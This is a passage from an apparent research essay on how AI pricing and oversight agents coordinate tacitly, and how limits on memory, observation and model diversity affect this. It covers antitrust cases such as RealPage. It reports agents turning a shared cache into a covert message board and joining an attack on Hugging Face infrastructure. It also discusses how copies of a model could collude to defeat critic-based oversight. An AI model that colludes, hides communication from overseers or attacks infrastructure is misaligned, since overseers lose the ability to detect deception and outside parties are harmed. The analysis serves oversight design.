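With five options, a score of 2.24 means two answers match 45% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The models matched far more often than people when nobody had asked them to coordinate, because their answers vary less. This is the more worrying result for an overseer, since agents could make the same choice without trying to.

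Models from the same family matched each other substantially better than models from different families did. On the Nottingham questions, people were clearly better at matching a partner than the mixed-family models were. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then took the first option in a shuffled list. Asked to choose among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people tended to pick 2000.

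A shared hint could offset these differences. One question asked the models to choose among five times of the week, and their answers split between two of them. When the prompt told the models to think as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all chose Saturday night, and the score rose to 4.74, which means they matched about 95% of the time. Operators who give different models the same system prompt may lose some of the benefit of using different models.

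In another of the games, which resembles the two towns, two players divide up discs on a board without talking, and both lose points for any disc they disagree on. GPT-oss behaved much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. When it was paired with recorded human choices, the joint score was about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people.

### Expecting a similar agent to choose alike

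Suppose agent A in the duopoly believes that agent B, a copy of it, will choose the same price as A with probability s, whichever price that is. Pricing high then earns A an average of 10s + 2(1−s), and pricing low earns 5s + 14(1−s). The high price looks better when

17s > 12, that is, when s is above about 71%.

The bandit algorithms Douglas and colleagues studied needed to match equally often, but they learned from experience and did not reason about each other.

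Philosophers disagree about whether A should reason this way. On one view, A should set the low price, because A's choice does not cause B's and the low price earns more whatever B does. On another, A should compare 10 with 5 and ignore the 14, because two copies running the same computation will reach the same answer. A designer needs to find out how the agents actually reason, but does not have to settle which view is right.

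Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, avoid the dispute by letting each firm decide in advance how its agent will respond to similarity. In one of their examples, each agent sees a number that measures how different the two agents are, and prices high if the number is at or below a threshold its firm set. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

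Given the duopoly's profits, thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium in which both agents always price high. If firm A lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent prices low 20% of the time. But the agents then differ by 0.1, so firm B's agent also prices low 10% of the time, and firm A earns 9.98 on average instead of 10. This small loss is enough to deter undercutting in a game with only one round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, showing agents a single number for how different they are can support every outcome that full access to each other's code would. If the number carries no information, only the equilibria of the stage game remain. In their experiments, however, policies that started at random and learned to respond to each other usually ended up defecting. Partial cooperation emerged when the researchers first trained policies to cooperate with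 copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

### Reading the other agent's program

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the duopoly, both firms could submit a program that prices high if the other program is identical to it and prices low otherwise. Both then earn 10. If firm A submits anything else, B's program prices low and A earns at most 5. The threat works within a single round, so the firms need neither patience nor memory.

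Comparing code letter by letter is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes, adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Earlier work proved that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

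Proofs of this kind may be impossible for large neural networks, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which instead studies programs that simulate each other. In the duopoly, such a program could price high unconditionally 10% of the time, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its price. Two of these programs always price high, because every chain of simulations eventually reaches an unconditional high price, after ten programs on average. A rival that always priced low would earn 5.9 on average. An agent that can query the model behind its counterpart might do something similar.

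Agents more often have partial information, such as knowing that they belong to the same model family. Duclaux and colleagues treat the amount of this information as something a designer can control. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, where mutual cooperation represents collusion, more information raised both the level of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the level that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. Hiding a counterpart's model, prompt and code therefore complements hiding its past actions.

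### Mixed algorithms, mixed models and more sellers

The other way to block these routes is to make the agents different from each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests this in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. The standard seller was a patient language-model agent with 32 billion parameters (a measure of model size), based on DeepSeek-R1. Each version had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods:

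| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard agents | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One standard, one that values only current profit | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two standard, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One standard, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| One standard, one Q-learner still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |
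| One standard, one with 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three standard agents | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four standard agents | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five standard agents | $1.51 | 3% | Never |

Prices never settled when a language-model agent faced a Q-learner, and the pair in which the Q-learner had stopped learning had the lowest price of any pair in the table. The language-model agent held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learner kept switching between prices, and the language-model agent eventually lowered its own price too. The Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners, and 1,000 periods is very little time for a Q-learner to adapt to a new rival, so prices might have risen again in a longer run.

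Mixing model sizes did almost nothing to prevent coordination. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it, so the difference in size gave each agent a role. Both models came from the same family, which makes this a weak test of diversity.

The figures for larger markets understate how far prices were above the competitive level, because they use the two-seller competitive price of $1.47 as the benchmark. The study's demand formula gives competitive prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Actual prices were 46% above those levels with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five. Three sellers charged what a monopolist owning all three products would. Going from three sellers to five still brought prices much closer to the competitive level, but five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 periods.

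In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, prices were much higher, but differences in patience and in access to prices again lowered them. A matched pair of patient agents set prices 57% above the benchmark. The figure was 36% when the agents differed in patience and 42% when they had unequal access to prices. Instructing both patient agents to avoid collusion lowered the price far more than either difference did, to $1.04, just above the cost of $1.

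All of these language-model agents kept a long history of their own results, and most could also see their rivals' prices. The experiments therefore show that some kinds of diversity weaken coordination based on past play, but they do not test whether diversity prevents coordination among agents with no history.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on very capable systems

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that no single condition has to prevent collusion, because a designer can impose several at once. His *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, considers highly capable systems that answer questions and might deceive their users. Some systems propose answers and others criticise them. Drexler expects collusion to be fragile when

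- there are many systems, and one honest critic is enough to expose a deception;
- the systems have different histories, knowledge and objectives;
- each makes a single decision, without memory of earlier ones, and sees little of what the others do; and
- the systems don't share knowledge of the situation they are in.

In a later version, he added that information should flow only through limited channels. He regards these conditions as natural ways to build reliable systems anyway.

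The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, all ten stay silent only 11% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, they all stay silent 80% of the time, so ten critics are no more likely to catch the deception than one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think you can get them to defect. Each could simulate a range of the others it might be facing, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites. Humans could not join because they cannot model such systems well enough. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to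 cooperate, but asked how they could stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later.

Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", and that so-called weak systems could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and strategic planning, so people could use them to build up defences. Drexler's report had also anticipated the objection about modelling, arguing that systems able to infer that others like themselves exist would also infer that different ones exist, including adversarial judges, and would correctly conclude that deception is risky.

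Copies are the hardest case for Drexler. Another participant in the discussion argued that copies have no reason to defect against each other if they treat their choices as linked, and that nobody knows how to build systems that would not treat them that way. Drexler replied that he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. He said designers should sometimes count several copies as a single source of information. He added that even copies cannot coordinate on new information they cannot share, or synchronize their actions without a common clock, and that an overseer can rerun a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves when circumstances change. The other participant was not satisfied, because people choosing what to work on need to know which approaches are likely to succeed, and collusion between copies seemed reasonably likely.

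Whether Yudkowsky or Drexler is right depends on how well very capable systems could predict each other without communicating. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if their predictions are accurate despite the differences a designer introduces, and Drexler's holds only if those differences survive as the systems become more capable. Aharon and colleagues' results modestly support Drexler, since mixing model families reduced matching and extra reasoning did not restore it. But those models are far from superintelligent and were not trained to predict one another.

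### What diversity adds

Limits on memory and observation stop an agent from rewarding or punishing its counterpart's past actions. Diversity among agents makes it harder for an agent to predict its counterpart without a record of those actions. A designer who wipes memory but runs copies of one model has done nothing to make that prediction harder, and in a game like the two towns, the wipes may make no difference.

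Buying models from different companies may not provide enough diversity. Models trained on largely the same text are likely to find many of the same things salient, and Cahyono's checking agents usually colluded again even when the newcomer was a different model. An overseer can test for this before deployment by giving each agent the same one-round problems separately and counting how often their answers match. Memory and observation cannot explain these matches, so if the rate is high, limiting them further will not help.

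## Auctions, price disclosure and rules on pricing software

Regulators have changed what real competitors can see of each other, either by hiding information or by publishing it. Auctions come closest to the theory because the organiser controls much of what bidders observe.

### Code bids in spectrum auctions

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio spectrum in particular areas. Companies bid on many licences at once over a series of rounds, and bidding stays open on every licence until nobody raises any bid. In the 1990s the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names after each round.

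Cramton and Schwartz (2000), in *Collusive Bidding*, explain why this format suited tacit coordination. A bidder could use its bids to tell a rival which licences to leave alone, and to punish a rival that ignored the message. All the licences stayed open until the auction ended, so a bidder could punish a rival within the same auction. Wiping the bidders' memories between auctions would not have prevented this punishment.

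Bidders put the messages in the last digits of their bids. Prices ran from tens of thousands of dollars to many millions, so a bidder could choose the last three digits almost for free, and three digits were enough to identify any of the 493 areas on sale. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2002) calls this code bidding. It is a real-life version of how Barlo and colleagues' players record history in the extra cents of a price.

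The economist Paul Klemperer describes the best-known case of a bidder using its bids to send a rival a message in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002). US West and a smaller company, McLeod, were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was area 378. US West then made two bids ending in 378, $313,378 and $62,378, for licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win and that US West had shown no interest in before. McLeod understood and stopped bidding in Rochester. It also had to raise its bids to win back the Iowa licences, so the punishment cost US West nothing.

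The public's financial loss is hard to estimate. Cramton and Schwartz studied the 1996–97 auction in which this happened and found negligible price differences between areas where bidders signalled and areas where they did not. But the bidders that used code bids and retaliation won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it overall, so Cramton and Schwartz suggest that the indirect losses may be large. When a threat works, the rival stays away, and the bidding on the protected licence shows little sign of the threat. The signallers may also have paid less for other reasons, such as being better at finding cheap licences.

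In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine for Mercury PCS over coded messages in the trailing digits of its bids. It also introduced "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose from nine set increments and so can't write codes into the digits. A company could still retaliate by bidding on a rival's licence and hoping that the rival guessed why.

The FCC next planned to withhold bidders' identities in a large 2006 auction unless enough companies signed up to make collusion unlikely. Enough did, so it published the names. In its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, it withheld them until bidding had closed. Bidding patterns in four auctions between 1995 and 2008 suggest that click-box bidding and anonymity made tacit collusion harder.

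The effect of anonymity on revenue is much less clear, because the auctions sold different frequencies in different years to different companies, and the FCC never ran the same sale with and without anonymity. Anonymity may also make the allocation less efficient. A small carrier might pay more for a licence if it knew that a large one was buying a neighbouring area, because its customers could then roam there with the same equipment. And if only two companies want a licence, each knows who made the other bid even if the FCC hides bidders' identities.

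Hiding bidders' identities also helped one group that coordinated openly. In the FCC's 2014–15 auction, Dish Network and two companies it financed had declared an agreement to coordinate, and they often bid on the same licence. Other bidders could see that several parties wanted it but not that they were connected, so demand looked stronger than it was. The FCC later refused the two companies about $3.3 billion in small-business discounts and banned most agreements of this kind.

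### When publishing prices raises them

Until 1993, Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete gave customers confidential discounts. The Danish competition authority then began to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices of those grades rose by 15–20% within a year.

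The three economists concluded that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. They think publication made it easier for producers to avoid competing on price. This is plausible, since a secret discount is tempting only as long as rivals don't find out. But the main evidence is a comparison of prices before and after publication, which makes it hard to rule out every other cause.

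Chile provides a better comparison because its rule requiring petrol stations to report their prices to a public website, introduced in 2012, took effect earlier in some areas than in others. Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used the difference in timing to separate the website's effect from changes in the price of oil, which affected all areas at once. Stations' margins rose by about 9% on average. They rose most where drivers did little searching, and rose least or even fell where drivers searched a lot. A general trend towards higher margins would not easily produce that pattern. Because margins are only a small part of the pump price, pump prices rose by much less than 9%.

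In Israel, by contrast, disclosure lowered prices. From 2015, large supermarket chains had to post the price of every item in every shop online. Ater and Rigbi estimate in *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* that prices fell by 4–5%. Few shoppers studied the data themselves, but journalists used it to compare chains, and the cheaper chains quoted those comparisons in their advertising.

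The duopoly helps to explain the difference. With probability p that a rival notices a price cut, the high price holds when

4 ≤ 5pδ/(1−δ).

Publication raises p. If buyers use the data, it also raises the gain from undercutting, because more of them switch to the cheaper seller. Suppose that before publication the gain is 4, δ is 0.8 and p is 0.15. The right side is then 3, below the gain of 4, so the firms compete. If publication raises p to 1, the right side becomes 20, and the gain would have to grow fivefold to keep the firms competing.

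Where sellers can coordinate, active buyers may not be enough to offset sellers' better monitoring of each other. Disclosure is more promising where prices are high simply because buyers can't compare them. That probably describes Israeli supermarkets, which sell thousands of items, better than it does a few concrete producers selling two standard grades.

### Data that only sellers could buy

Agri Stats, an American company, collected prices, costs and output from the largest producers of chicken, pork and turkey and sold them reports on one another. It sold its information only to sellers, refusing grocers, restaurants and farmers. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the case, the information was 6 to 13 days old in the weekly reports and 30 to 60 days old in the monthly ones. The sales reports ranked each processor's price for a product against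 the others' and showed how much more the processor would earn by charging the national average price.

Some product categories had only two participating processors, in which case each can work out the other's price from an average. A processor that charges $3.00 and sees a simple average of $3.20 knows that the other charges $3.40.

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low as to cut one that it showed to be high. Without the reports' influence, one would expect the two to be about equally likely. Rysman also measured what happened when the reports started or stopped:

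| Change | Effect on prices |
|---|---|
| Pork reports stopped | Fell by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey reports stopped | Fell by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon reports started | Rose by more than 20% |
| Bacon reports stopped | Fell by about 8.6% |

These estimates allow for other influences on prices, but Rysman worked for the plaintiffs. Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports because of private antitrust lawsuits, and processors worried about those lawsuits might have priced more cautiously even if the reports had continued. Worry about lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the rise after bacon reporting began.

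Under the settlement the government proposed in May 2026, Agri Stats must end its sales reports. It may not give processors most data on individual plants, or any information less than 45 days old on average. It must also offer the great majority of its remaining reports to any purchaser on fair terms. The court has required Agri Stats to follow these terms since May 18 while the court considers the settlement. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) invited public comments for 60 days from June 5.

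Giving buyers access to the reports increases their bargaining power, but sellers can still use the reports to monitor each other. In Denmark and Chile, prices rose even though buyers had the same data as sellers.

### The settlement with RealPage

The largest test so far of a rule about what data pricing software may access involves the rent-software company RealPage. The Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential records to set rents for competing buildings. The parties agreed on terms in November 2025. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported a judge's approval on May 19, 2026, and a July filing by the Department of Justice (2026) treats the judgment as entered. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

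The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats the data the software uses to recommend a rent (at "runtime") differently from the data RealPage uses to train the models behind it:

| Data | To recommend a rent | To train the models |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord's own records and public information | Allowed | Allowed |
| Other landlords' nonpublic data | Banned, with two narrow exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
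| Nonpublic data about rivals that a landlord enters itself | Not banned for that landlord, but RealPage may not pass it to others | Banned |

The middle row has two exceptions, one for surveys from before October 2024 and one for buildings with less than two years of records. If the owner of such a building has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same borrowed data, or the same invented demand curve, for competing owners in one area. This rule keeps rivals from basing their rents on a common input, so it is closer to the diversity that Drexler recommends than to a limit on observation.

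The Department of Justice (2025) explains the age limit by the length of leases. Most American leases run for 12 months and only about 7% run longer, so the terms treat any record at least 16 months old as coming from an expired lease. Even with old data, RealPage's three current models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between cities, and any new model must treat the country as a whole. Only one of the three, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer, can be trained on other landlords' rents.

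Some terms concern how the software behaves. According to the complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but could recommend one above the matching ceiling. RealPage must now let recommendations fall below the floor by as much as they may exceed the ceiling. It may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it hard to reject them.

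The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor serves for three years, which can be extended by 18 months, and may inspect the code and the training records. The monitor therefore has access to information that the landlords no longer have. The government can also reopen the case within five years if the terms prove inadequate.

### Objections to the terms

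The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favours stronger enforcement, raised several doubts before the judge ruled. In the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), David Fisher points to the data that landlords may enter themselves. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one could collect the others' plans and type them in, and the software could then base its recommendation on the whole market's nonpublic data. Exchanging such plans may be illegal in itself, but Fisher doubts that the government can police every local market. (He thinks RealPage may also train its models on this data, but the judgment bans that.)

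Fisher also finds the central ban ambiguous. It covers data from properties that do not share an owner with "a Subject Property", meaning one that receives recommendations. If the phrase refers to one building at a time, RealPage may not use any competitor's private data for that building. If it refers to all of RealPage's clients together, the ban covers only data from landlords who are not clients, and the company could keep using each client's data to advise the others. Fisher thinks the wording favours the first reading. The government's explanation also supports that reading, since it describes recommendations as based only on public information and the owner's own nonpublic data.

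His most fundamental objection is that landlords don't need each other's data to coordinate. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a city. Each landlord would know that its competitors had probably received similar advice, and could safely raise its rents by 10%. The recommendation would be a focal point, like the shared hint that led language models to choose Saturday night. Limits on the age or detail of the data wouldn't prevent this, although the monitor could notice it.

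The government replied that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). It is too early to know whether the settlement has affected rents. In related litigation, North Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV reported the federal approval, while another federal court approved the settlement of renters' claims in October (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

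The government has since proposed stricter terms for Willow Bridge, one of the landlords it sued. The company manages over 240,000 homes, many of them for owners who compete with each other. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (July 2026), Willow Bridge's own software could not use outsiders' nonpublic data of any age, even for training, or pool data from different clients. The company also could not license software that a vendor has trained on other landlords' data. Willow Bridge therefore seems unable to use a model that RealPage trained in the way RealPage's own judgment permits.

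### How old the data must be

Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, exchanging historic data is unlikely to restrict competition. There is no fixed age at which data become historic, because that depends on the market, but one example is information several times older than the average pricing cycle or contract. For American flats with 12-month leases, that would suggest waiting several years, rather than the 12 to 16 months in the RealPage judgment. However, the European test concerns exchanges between competitors, while the American limit applies only to training and is combined with restrictions on location.

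The guidelines also treat genuinely aggregated figures, which make it hard to work out any one company's data, as much safer than individual ones. The 2011 version added a warning about markets with a few stable competitors. If the average price fell below a certain level, the competitors could assume that one of them had cheated and all retaliate, as in Green and Porter's price war.

The duopoly shows how little an age limit may do to prevent punishment. Suppose a firm finds out about a price cut only after L rounds, and has no other way to notice it. An undercutting firm earns 14 for L rounds and 5 afterwards. Undercutting doesn't pay when

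10 ≥ 14(1−δᴸ) + 5δᴸ, that is, when δᴸ ≥ 4/9.

At an interest rate of 10% a year, this holds for any delay up to about eight and a half years. The 45-day delay in the Agri Stats settlement would make almost no difference to firms this patient. For agents with a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which many of the simulations use, it would stop holding at a delay of 16 rounds, or 16 minutes if they reprice every minute.

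Real firms are less reliable than this calculation assumes. Managers leave, demand changes, and a price war over something that happened years ago would be hard to organise. Age limits probably do more to stop firms from matching each other's current prices than to prevent retaliation, since last year's rents are a poor guide to what the building next door charges now. It therefore makes sense to judge the limits mainly by whether they make firms price independently.

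### State laws

Several American states have gone beyond individual settlements, but they differ on whether public information counts:

- **New York** bans landlords from using algorithmic tools to set rents. Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) gives December 15, 2025 as the starting date and reports that RealPage sued to challenge the ban.
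- **California**'s law covers all industries and took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm summary in Squire Patton Boggs' *State legislation increasingly targets pricing technologies* describes its definition of a "common pricing algorithm" as broad enough to include tools that use competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. Using one is illegal as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and so is coercing another firm to adopt one.
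- **Connecticut** restricts its ban to software that uses nonpublic competitor data, such as actual rents and occupancy. Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut passes state antitrust statute* (2026) calls it the first state law to make that limit explicit.
- **New Jersey**'s law takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper (2026), it focuses on tools that gather nonpublic information from two or more landlords and process it with an algorithm. Greenberg Traurig's *New Jersey enacts algorithmic rent setting law* adds that a breach counts as a violation of the state's antitrust act.

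A ban on using nonpublic data addresses vendors that pool their clients' confidential information, but not sellers that each run their own software and read each other's prices online. The Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues studied needed only the previous round's prices to coordinate, and many real shops display their prices publicly. California's law covers public data, but the offence of using a common algorithm still requires an agreement, which tacit coordination does not involve.

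### Barring responses to rivals' prices

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes making it illegal to use a pricing algorithm with certain properties, whether or not the firms had an agreement. He mainly targets algorithms that reward and punish rivals, in line with his definition of collusion. A court could check for these properties by reading an algorithm's code, or by feeding it different data and recording its prices. A court cannot inspect a manager's strategy in this way.

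It is hard to define the banned properties without also banning ordinary competition. Harrington suggests letting algorithms learn in simulated markets, comparing those that collude with those that don't, and looking for features found only in those that collude. Researchers would also have to check whether banning those features made the algorithms worse at legitimate tasks, such as responding to changes in demand.

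In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue for broader regulation because algorithms can raise prices without collusion. They suggest keeping rivals' prices out of pricing algorithms or limiting how often firms can change prices.

The duopoly shows the harm they have in mind. Suppose firm B's software instantly matches whatever firm A charges, and A can count on B not to change the software. Each firm earns 5 if A prices low and 10 if A prices high, so A prices high even in a single round. Neither firm remembers anything, and A doesn't respond to B. Harrington's test might miss this case if it looked only for punishments of past price cuts, but a ban on using rivals' prices would prevent the high price.

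Bichler and colleagues' experiments with language-model agents give the broader ban some support. Hiding the rival's past prices lowered prices, though not to competitive levels. But memoryless learners can reach high prices without seeing rivals' prices at all.

Enforcement is the most serious problem. A firm can infer a good deal about its rivals' prices from its own sales. Win-stay, lose-shift uses only the firm's own last price and profit, so software that followed it would comply with the ban and still sustain the duopoly's high price if the firms were patient. A regulator could not ban firms from using their own sales figures without making pricing software useless. Random demand makes these inferences less reliable, so the ban would probably still have some effect.

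A manager could also read rivals' prices and adjust the software by hand every morning, though that would at least slow the response. Inspectors can test whether an algorithm uses a rival's price directly by changing that price in its input and leaving everything else the same. They would have to do this for thousands of sellers whose software keeps learning, whereas the RealPage monitor has one company to inspect.

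The other objection is that responding to rivals' prices is a large part of competition. When one shop gets cheaper supplies and cuts its price, others that match it pass the saving on to customers who never compare shops. Under a ban, those customers would go on paying the old price until their shop noticed it was losing sales. But the first shop has more reason to cut its price if nobody can match it quickly. The Department of Justice makes this point in the Agri Stats case, noting that companies might not cut prices if they expect rivals to see the cut and follow. Which effect is larger depends on how many customers shop around and whether the sellers were already coordinating.

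A narrower rule could let software respond to a rival's current price but not to its past ones. The software could still legally match a rival's sale, but it couldn't keep its price low to punish a rival that had already raised its price again. But sellers can threaten each other through current prices alone, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, unless they all have to change prices at the same moment.

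Western Australia requires petrol stations to report the next day's price by a set time in the afternoon and then keep it for 24 hours, and the state publishes all the prices. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied the stations in Perth, the state capital. Over several years BP, the largest chain, used its own prices to teach its rivals a pattern in which everyone raised prices on Thursdays and then cut them by about two cents a day, and margins rose. The rule stopped stations from responding to each other within the day, but publication gave them all an exact record of each other's prices from the day before.

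## What useful function is lost, and designs that keep it

The records that let agents punish a price cut also let them reward good work, so limits on memory and observation have a cost. Its size depends on the task. Five useful functions rely on information about a counterpart, but most of them need much less than a full history:

| Function | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity (returning a partner's help) | What this partner did last time, or just how well the last round went |
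| Reputation (behaving well because later partners will hear of it) | Some word from earlier partners, which can be a single label |
| Avoiding fraud | Whether this counterpart has cheated recently |
| Division of labour | Which tasks are finished, and their results |
| Learning from a partner's errors | How often each kind of work turns out to be wrong |

Reciprocity is the hardest function to protect because it needs the same minimum information that win-stay, lose-shift needs to sustain the duopoly's high price. No cap on the amount of information can therefore preserve reciprocity and prevent the high price. The effect of a reputation record depends on what it contains. Labelling sellers that shipped faulty goods protects buyers from fraud, but labelling sellers that undercut someone would protect a cartel. Division of labour and learning from errors need no record of how agents treated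 each other.

For reputation to work, agents also need more than the ability to recognize each other. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study players who remember everyone they have met but rarely meet the same partner again, in a population where a few never cooperate. In this setting, cooperation is impossible unless paired players can talk to each other. A designer who shows agents' names but blocks messages about third parties may therefore still destroy reputation.

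### What forgetting costs

In theory, limiting memory can greatly reduce cooperation. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) models players on a network who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and sometimes copy the successful ones. On a network where most players would cooperate in single-round games only once the benefit reached ten times the cost, the paper's formulas lower the required ratio to 3.4 if players remember their partner's last move, and to 1.9 if they also remember their own. Longer memories lower it further, mainly when partners are likely to keep meeting. But the formulas assume that players make no mistakes, and any errors at all remove the advantage for players who follow a fixed response to their partner's last move.

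Agents with a short memory can keep most of the cooperation that a full memory supports. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) limits how many past payoffs players consider when deciding whose strategy to copy. When a partner gained three times what the helper gave up, players cooperated 52% of the time if they compared average payoffs and 37% if they compared only the last round's. When the partner gained ten times what the helper gave up, the figures were 98% and 51%. Remembering two or three recent payoffs brought cooperation close to the level for full averages.

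Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment on division of labour in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four language-model agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for saving notes. Two of the agents had the same calculation to do, but each received only half of the inputs. For example, both might have to multiply the digit sums of two numbers, with each agent given a different one of the numbers. No prompt mentioned other agents. When all four agents shared a store, both members of the pair gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in an independently built version of the experiment. With private stores, this never happened.

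The store showed only the names and values of entries, with no author or history, so the two agents needed only a labelled number from each other. They also had to look at the right time. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents running GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50.

Any shared store is also a communication channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an investigation into how agents in OpenAI's test environments turned a shared package cache into a message board in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. The researchers recommend separating shared state, keeping each agent's entries under its own prefix, and logging it all. Complete separation would also have ended the useful cooperation,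 so a designer has to give agents the results they need by another route.

Memory also helps teams that know they are teams. In *LEGOMem* (2025), teams with a memory of procedures had a task completion rate over 12 percentage points higher than teams without one. This memory mattered most in the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the work. Performance dropped noticeably when only the agents doing the tasks had it, though it stayed above that of teams without memory. A designer could therefore probably wipe every agent's memory except the orchestrator's and keep much of the benefit. *Learning to Share* (2026) reports that a shared memory with a learned filter cut the average completion time of parallel teams by 8.4 minutes and raised their success rate.

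Other tasks suffer little when agents' memory is limited. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents competed for shared resources at the same moment. They deadlocked in 90% of runs without memory, 85% when they remembered the last three steps, and 90% when they remembered five. With only 20 runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

What an agent remembers can matter more than how much it remembers. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems*, Pedada, Dhavala and Patil (2026) had an agent build a dashboard to a formatting specification. They later had it rebuild the dashboard with new data, but did not repeat the specification. The agent succeeded in 0 of 12 trials without memory, 8 of 12 with the full transcript, and 12 of 12 with a selective memory, which used half as many input tokens as the transcript. The selective memory kept instructions, descriptions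 of the data, tool settings and rules for the output, and discarded the agent's reasoning, tool logs and failed attempts.

The gap between 8 and 12 is not statistically significant, and the selective version also started from the old dashboard, which alone could have preserved the formatting. On 24 workplace tasks where users could repeat their instructions, the agent completed 19 without memory, 17 with the transcript and 23 with selective memory, but these differences are not significant either. Still, selective memory discards much of what could preserve an understanding between agents. Cahyono's checking agents mostly kept colluding when they lost only one part of their memory, so keeping only text that people wrote or programs generated would be safer.

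### Records that expire

Forgetting can even make a market work better. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality changes over time and buyers who leave reviews. Suppose a good product is worth 2 to buyers, a bad one is worth nothing, and either costs 1 to supply. Each seller gets about ten chances to sell a year, and about once a year its quality is redrawn at random, with a 40% chance of being good. Averaged across sellers, a product is worth 0.8, which is less than it costs to supply.

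If the platform shows every review forever, trade eventually stops. Every good seller at some point turns bad, sells a bad product and gets a negative review. As the review ages, buyers' estimate of that seller's product rises back towards 0.8 but never exceeds it. Nobody buys from the seller again, so nobody discovers whether it has become good.

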